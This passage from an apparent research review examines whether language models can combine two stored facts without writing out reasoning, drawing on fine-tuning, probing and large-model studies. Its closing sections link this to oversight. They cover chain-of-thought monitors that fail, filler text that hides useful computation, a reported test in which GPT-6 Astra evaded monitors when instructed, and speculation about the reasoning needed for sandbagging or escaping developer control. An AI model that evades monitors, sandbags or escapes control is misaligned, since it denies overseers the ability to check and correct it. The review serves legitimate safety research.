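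Mehri and Schütze repeated this with 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, including the city of a company's headquarters, the official language of a town's country and bands of latitude. Each model saw every new fact 80 times, in four wordings over 20 passes through the data. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, so too little training can't explain a failure on new places.

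For each relation, the researchers compared three measures:

- Generalization is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects, in a wording that it did not see in training.
- Recall is the original model's accuracy on the original relation, for example on which continent Paris is in.
- Linear readability, which the researchers call "pre-linearity", measures how well a linear probe can read the original answer from the original model's vector for the subject.

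The third measure needs a little more explanation. The researchers take the vector h at the last token of "Paris" and reduce it to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_kᵀ(h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average vector, v_k is one of the 16 directions in which the subjects' vectors vary most, and σ_k is the standard deviation along that direction. The probe computes the probabilities of the continents as softmax(Wz + b), learning only W and b. It is deliberately weak, so it can identify the continent only if places on the same continent lie close together in a simple arrangement. The researchers test it on subjects it was not trained on, and subtract from its score the score of always giving the most common answer.

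Across the 70 relations, linear readability predicted generalization strongly in every model. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation (Pearson's r) among the 11 models:

| Predictor of generalization | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, holding recall constant | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, holding four other properties constant | 0.70 to 0.82 |
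| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, holding linear readability constant | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four properties are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a public pretraining corpus. Linear readability accounts for 76% to 85% of the differences between relations, based on the square of the correlation. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories barely changed the result in the one model the researchers tested this way.

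The wrong answers also suggest linear structure. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has treated Munich as an Asian city. Mehri and Schütze translated such errors back into the original answers and found that 21.5% matched one of the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors among subjects. For the original model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors match neither set, but the probe accounts for more of them than the original model's recall does.

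There is some reason to be cautious about the correlation, because the probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task, which is to learn from some labelled places how to classify the rest. If a simple classifier can do this from the original vectors, it's not very surprising that fine-tuning a whole network can do it too. The result is still useful, because the model could have used its ability to recall continents, including any computation in later layers, and recall was the weaker predictor. But the researchers did not vary how linear any relation was, so they have not shown that linearity causes the generalization.

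The study contains no two-hop questions, and it uses real subjects whose continents are natural facts. The model never learns "Europe is crab" as a separate fact, so getting from Paris to Europe to crab only resembles a two-hop chain. The model has to infer the link from examples about individual places, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to infer which months are even. The study also doesn't measure how linearly readable a fact is after fine-tuning has taught it, so it would be premature to call the fact about Hay's birth city inert in Mehri and Schütze's sense. A linear probe at the word "Hay" could be worth trying.

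### Separating the real entity from the natural fact

The semi-synthetic test differs from the fully synthetic one in two ways. Scala is a real entity, and the fact about who created it is a natural fact. Llama's success could depend on either difference.

An experimenter could separate them by joining two invented facts at a real entity. Llama might learn from one document that Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala and from another that Scala's mascot is a heron, then be asked for the mascot of Nadia's favourite language. If Llama can answer such questions without CoT, a well-known bridge entity is enough. If it fails but can still name Scala's creator, the problem is with the second fact.

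Feng and colleagues came close to this when they taught OLMo random links between real cities and animals. But OLMo's training included examples that used these links for other people, and the mascot test would exclude such examples. The four explanations below lead to different predictions about the mascot test.

### Facts in the wrong layers

Fine-tuning may store both invented facts in layers that suit a first hop. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning stored most of a new fact in OLMo's early and middle layers. If Llama is similar, Hay's birth city is mainly available before the model has identified Russ's spouse. Pretraining, by contrast, may have stored Scala's creator in later layers as well. This would explain why an invented fact works better in first position, and if it is right, the model should fail the mascot question.

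Balesni and colleagues tried to store the facts in the right order across layers, and this did not help, but they may have put the second facts in layers that were still too early. A stronger objection to the layer-order explanation is that OLMo could often use "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" as a second hop after ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the new fact must have been available in late layers. Nief and colleagues also found that Llama can recall new facts in its last layers, though their prompts contained the name, so attention could read it, whereas the two-hop question does not contain "Hay". Wrong layer order could explain a low score, but it does not easily explain a score of zero with a loss no better than chance.

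Biran and colleagues' method of copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one would test this explanation well. Applied to the question about Russ, it would let Llama's lower layers process the vector again and possibly retrieve Hay's birth city. If "Showing" then becomes much more probable than other cities, both facts are usable and only their order was wrong. The experimenter would have to choose the layers on one set of questions and test them on another, since trying many pairs of layers will produce some correct answers by chance. Repeating the staged training with the second facts in Llama's last eight layers would also be worthwhile.

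### A bridge that works as an output but not as an input

Balesni and colleagues suspect that Llama forms the wrong kind of vector for Hay. When it learns who Russ's spouse is, training rewards a vector that makes "Hay" the most probable next token. When it learns where Hay was born, the word "Hay" is in the text, and training attaches the city to the vector that this word produces. The two vectors need not be alike. With CoT, the mismatch doesn't matter, because the model writes "Hay" and then processes the word as part of its input.

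The results of Shi and of Zhang and colleagues support this explanation, since in both cases a new first hop worked better once it led to a vector that the second hop could already use. Jang and colleagues' swaps show that such a mismatch can be severe, since one unsuitable vector blocked almost every fact the model had learned.

But Llama also learned Scala only as an output when it learned Nadia's favourite language, yet it could use Scala to find Odersky. The explanation must therefore also assume that pretraining had already made the two kinds of vector for Scala compatible. That is plausible for a language that appears in so much text. It is less clear why the two kinds of vector would be incompatible for "Hay", an ordinary word that Llama had often read and predicted before. The mismatch would have to concern the invented person and not just the token.

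Balesni and colleagues' auxiliary losses do not settle the matter, because they never produced the right bridge vector for new people. A more direct experiment would take the vector that Llama forms when it reads "Hay" in "In which city was Hay born?" and insert it into the two-hop question, in place of the vector for Russ's spouse. If the vector goes into a low layer, the model can start the second retrieval from the beginning, which would also help if the facts were in the wrong order. If it goes in where Llama normally identifies a bridge entity and the answer becomes "Showing", the second lookup already worked and only lacked a suitable input. The same swap with Nadia and Scala would show what a successful result looks like.

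### Too few facts about the bridge

Perhaps Llama has no real concept of Hay. It was trained on two facts about her, whereas its training data mentioned Scala in tutorials, job advertisements and arguments about programming languages. In an online discussion of the two-hop results, a reader suggested that a model forms a single reusable representation of a thing only when that thing supports many inferences. One of the researchers found this plausible. It could also explain the mismatch between output and input, because training puts more pressure on a model to represent an entity consistently when the entity appears in many roles.

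The biographies of invented people offer some indirect support, since models extracted facts much more easily when the presentation was varied. Other results count against it. Wang and colleagues' entities had 20 facts each and Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people had eight, yet the models could not combine facts that had appeared only on their own. Many facts per entity are evidently not enough in small models trained from scratch. Nief and colleagues found little difference between real and invented actors, but their one-hop questions did not require the model to connect two facts through an actor.

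An experimenter could test this by training a pretrained model on 5, 20 or 100 additional facts about Hay in separate documents. The documents should describe her job, friends and habits, and name her sometimes at the beginning and sometimes at the end. None of them should combine facts or mention Showing. If Llama begins to answer the question about Russ's spouse as the number of facts grows, it had lacked familiarity with Hay. More training on Hay's name could help by itself, so a control group of other bridge entities should receive the same amount of text, which only repeats their two original facts.

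### No lookup for the second hop

The remaining explanation concerns the second fact rather than the bridge entity. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches a model to answer questions that name Hay, but it may not teach the upper layers to find the city when the question doesn't name her and the lower layers have only just identified her. In contrast, the fact about who created Scala has probably appeared as a second hop in pretraining, for example in a sentence about the inventor of some company's main programming language.

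This agrees best with the experiments on small transformers, in which facts usually failed as second hops if they had never served as one. It also fits the difference between Nadia and Hay, because Zhang and colleagues' models could eventually use an unpractised fact as a first hop. The main evidence against it is again the mayor of Tokyo, which OLMo could use as a second hop to a considerable extent without having seen it used that way. In a pretrained model, practice with the particular fact seems helpful but not strictly necessary, at least if the bridge is as familiar as Tokyo.

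Llama did practise two-hop questions on the 450 demonstrated triplets, and Jang and colleagues found that practice in retrieving some facts can carry over to others. But the model has to learn something different in each case. The list prompt worked for nearly every country after one fixed change to a vector. The same approach can't turn the vector for a description such as "Russ's spouse" into the right person, because that person is different in each question. Llama has to learn a lookup that responds to each bridge entity separately, and it could answer the 450 practice questions by memorizing them instead.

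An experimenter could add that practice for Hay without linking Russ to Showing. Ten other invented people could also have Hay as their best friend, and Llama could be trained to answer directly where each person's best friend was born. Memorizing these answers takes ten new links, while composing them takes only one additional copy of Hay's birth city in the upper layers, so composing now has an advantage. The test question is still where Russ's spouse was born. If Llama answers it correctly after training on the ten examples, but not after training on ten additional single facts about Hay instead, the best explanation is that it had lacked the second-hop lookup. A direct link from Russ to the city could not explain the improvement, because the phrase "Russ's spouse" never appears in a two-hop example.

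## How far the results carry over to large models and natural facts

Most of these experiments used Llama 3 8B, which is small by current standards, whereas people mostly ask larger models about real things. Testing how well large models silently combine natural facts requires real questions whose answers the models are unlikely to have memorized.

### A number as the bridge

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results for questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts appear in many documents, but hardly anyone writing about Tesla has a reason to mention radon. A model that answers "radon" has probably used the number 86, the bridge entity, as an intermediate step. Such questions are easy to write because a tester can join any fact that ends in a number to any fact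 that starts from one.

The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning first:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at about chance. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

GPT-4's two-hop score may not reflect much composition. A model that knows only that Tesla died in his eighties has a one in ten chance of guessing the element whose atomic number equals his age at death. But such vague knowledge can't explain a score of 60%.

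Greenblatt obtained the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 with filler text after each question, a count from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as the filler. Neither addition gives the model new information, but a transformer computes a vector at every position in the prompt, so extra text gives it more positions at which to work on the question. Extra text doesn't add layers, so a lack of layers can't explain all the failures without filler.

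Layers may matter more for longer chains. A three-hop question requires a model to join facts twice. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at each join 60% of the time, independently, it would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of these questions, which is close to its actual 34%. Four hops should then give 0.6³, or about 22%, but the model was near chance, and accumulating errors don't explain that drop. One possible reason is that each further hop has to start at a later layer, until too few layers are left.

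The three large models in *ImplicitHop*, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, showed a similar drop on longer chains of Wikidata facts. The researchers removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if an entity's name revealed a later one. Models could still answer these questions from memory more easily than Greenblatt's. One question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and an article about Steven Spielberg is likely to mention both the film and the year.

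Another test put the facts in the prompt, with invented names for all the entities and 16 decoy chains mixed in. All three models then answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. The models clearly understood the questions, so they had trouble with the same kind of chain from memory because they had to retrieve the facts from their parameters. Even with the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered only 29% of six-hop questions correctly, and the other two models were at chance.

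### GPT-6 Astra

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that the set of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

An informal test posted online compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester had seen early signs that Astra could solve, without CoT, maths problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. The tester suspected that Astra had trained on those problems, so they made up new questions. Each model answered each of the 24 prompts at least 20 times. Most prompts told the model to give its answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

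Four of the prompts ask for a chemical element. Its atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and a certain city's international airport bears that inventor's name. The prompts differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
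| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The first version takes about three steps, from the city to the inventor, from the surname to its length, and from that number to the element. The last takes about six. Few airports are named after inventors, so Astra could sometimes have guessed the inventor without identifying Belgrade. But if it had only guessed this way, the extra steps should have made little difference.

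These four prompts are among those the tester found most instructive, so they probably exaggerate the typical difference between the models. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

A change in architecture might explain the improvement. According to media reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, Astra is a looped transformer. Zhang and colleagues used a network of this kind to make a fact stored once available for either hop. If Astra works similarly, we may be able to infer little about it from Llama's failure with Russ and Hay. The fully synthetic test would be worth repeating on a large looped model.

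### What could explain the gap

GPT-4o and three smaller models scored at chance when both facts were invented, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. The two tests differ in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of these differences separately.

Model size is the most obvious difference. GPT-4o is presumably much larger than Llama 3 8B but did no better at silently combining two invented facts, so greater size alone was not enough, at least up to GPT-4o's size. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a leading 2026 model, and Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how silent composition depends on size.

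For facts in the prompt, size or the amount of training does seem to matter. *Physics of Language Models* trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and none reliably beat guessing on two-hop birth-year questions, even though each prompt was only seven short sentences long. Mixing different types of layers, rewording the prompt and changing the answer format did not make the models reliable. The models that scored 100% in *ImplicitHop* are much larger and were probably trained on far more text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

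Shi comes closest to isolating the effect of how the model learned the first fact. He used 213 two-hop questions about real people and things, taught the model a false first fact, such as a new country of citizenship, and left the second fact natural. He also measured how well the unmodified model answered the original questions:

| Model | Original first fact | New first fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New first fact, Shi's added loss term |
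|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

Doubling the model's size raised the first two scores by about the same amount, so the disadvantage of ordinary fine-tuning only fell from 24 to 23 percentage points. The added loss term, which also helped Llama in Shi's semi-synthetic test, more than removed this disadvantage. The scoring is generous, but the order is the same under Shi's stricter rule: the 7B model scored 35% on its original facts, at most 20% with the other training methods he compared, and 50% with the added term.

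Some of that disadvantage probably comes from the old fact, since the model may still connect the person with the old country. An invented person doesn't have one. The bridge entities are also real and familiar, so the experiment does not show whether the same term would help with Hay.

How often the model saw each fact is a weaker explanation. Llama probably read many natural facts far more often than the facts about Russ and Hay, but it could use the fact about Nadia after even fewer repetitions. Wang and colleagues' small transformer also failed to combine two unexposed facts after very long training. No one seems to have varied only the number of repetitions in a fully synthetic test on a large pretrained model.

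The same is true of how well connected the bridge entity is. The number 86 appears in many contexts, while Llama had learned only two facts about Hay. But a familiar bridge entity doesn't guarantee that a model will combine the facts. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o did far worse when the bridge was a year than when it was a country, although models' training data certainly contains a lot about the year 1921.

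Shortcuts are possible with any natural facts, but the head and answer entities in Greenblatt's questions are so loosely related that shortcuts probably explain only a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's score. The more likely explanations are that Gemini 3 Pro is better at combining facts than the models in the fully synthetic test, and that it had learned both of the facts it needed to combine in a form it could use.

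### Reinforcement learning on fictional worlds

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that practice with invented facts helps models combine real ones. The researchers fine-tuned small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to imitate a given text. One of their datasets consists of small fictional worlds, each with 25 people and an article about each person. A typical question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"

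Training on the fictional worlds improved the models' scores on five real-world benchmarks, by 56% to 131% in relative terms for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. The facts in those worlds could not have helped with real questions, so the models must have learned something more general.

Part of the improvement from training could have come from learning how to format an answer. The researchers checked this by rewarding some models only for putting the answer between the required markers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on the HotpotQA benchmark (where 1 is a perfect score), but the Qwen3 models gained little. Most of the Qwen3 models' improvement from the full training must therefore have come from something else.

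None of this required latent composition, though. The prompt contained all 25 articles about the fictional people, and the benchmark questions also came with the paragraphs needed to answer them. The models saw worked examples of chain of thought and wrote out their reasoning before answering. As training went on, that reasoning contained the correct intermediate answers more often. So the models were getting better at finding the bridge entity in a text and writing it down, neither of which is possible in a no-CoT test of stored facts. These results don't show whether the models also got better at combining facts silently, which a researcher could test by giving the trained models Greenblatt's questions.

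### From two hops to oversight

The failure at two hops isn't general. Llama could silently combine the fact about Nadia with one it already knew, and larger models can answer many questions about natural facts that take two or three hops. A general failure would have suggested, as Balesni and colleagues argued, that models must also write out the reasoning behind a seriously harmful act. A limit on longer chains might still help an overseer, but it may not last. In January 2026, the best models were near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. By the autumn, Astra was answering some questions that take at least four steps. The question sets differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but an overseer relying on a three-hop limit would have had to reconsider within the year.

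It is also hard to say how many hops a harmful act takes. The tester who compared Astra with Sol admits to guessing that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes zero to three hops. The tester also guessed that sandbagging that survives serious attempts to detect it would take more, and that escaping from the developer's control would take many. Trivia questions may also underestimate what an agent can do with facts from files and messages in its prompt, since the models in *ImplicitHop* were far better at combining facts they could read.

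Even when a task requires CoT, a monitor may not be able to tell from it what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, at three levels of dependence on the written reasoning. Filler text poses a related problem, since counting from 1 to 300 improved the answers of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 but gave a monitor nothing to interpret.

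Reasons like these support the direct tests of monitoring that Balesni and colleagues now recommend. One of the researchers gave two more reasons not to draw conclusions about agents from their results. The team had only asked models below the frontier to answer simple questions, and it had no clean explanation for what it found.

OpenAI tested Astra more directly by instructing it to evade the company's monitors, and concluded that models of its class could do so under adversarial conditions. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A two-hop test could not have shown any of this, because it doesn't measure whether a model tends to evade a monitor or whether the monitor would detect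 it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind has also reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its chain of thought remains legible.

Direct tests cover only the tasks that the testers thought of, and a model that evades a monitor when told to may not try without being told. These tests also give little reason to expect the same result from the next model, especially if its architecture is different.

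In an online discussion, one reader argued that Balesni and colleagues had given up on basic findings too quickly. The reader especially valued results showing how models learn differently from people, because they reveal where it is wrong to think of a model as a weaker human. The reversal curse had changed this reader's views more than a study that observed agents directly, and the reader argued that failing to find a similar limit in two-hop questions did not rule out others. One of the researchers conceded that they might have overreacted to unexpected results. The reader, in turn, expected direct tests to become more informative as models come closer to being dangerous.

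Someone who learns on Monday that Russ is married to Hay, and on Tuesday that Hay was born in Showing, can usually say where Russ's spouse was born without thinking aloud. Llama couldn't do this in the fully synthetic test, although it knew both facts. This difference might matter to a developer fine-tuning a model on internal documents, if one document says which team runs a safety test and another says which server that team uses. A direct test of whether the model can silently work out where the safety test runs would need a task that requires both facts. The two-hop results suggest trying three versions of that task: one with both facts in the prompt, one with both learned from separate documents, and one with one fact learned from a document and the other known from pretraining.
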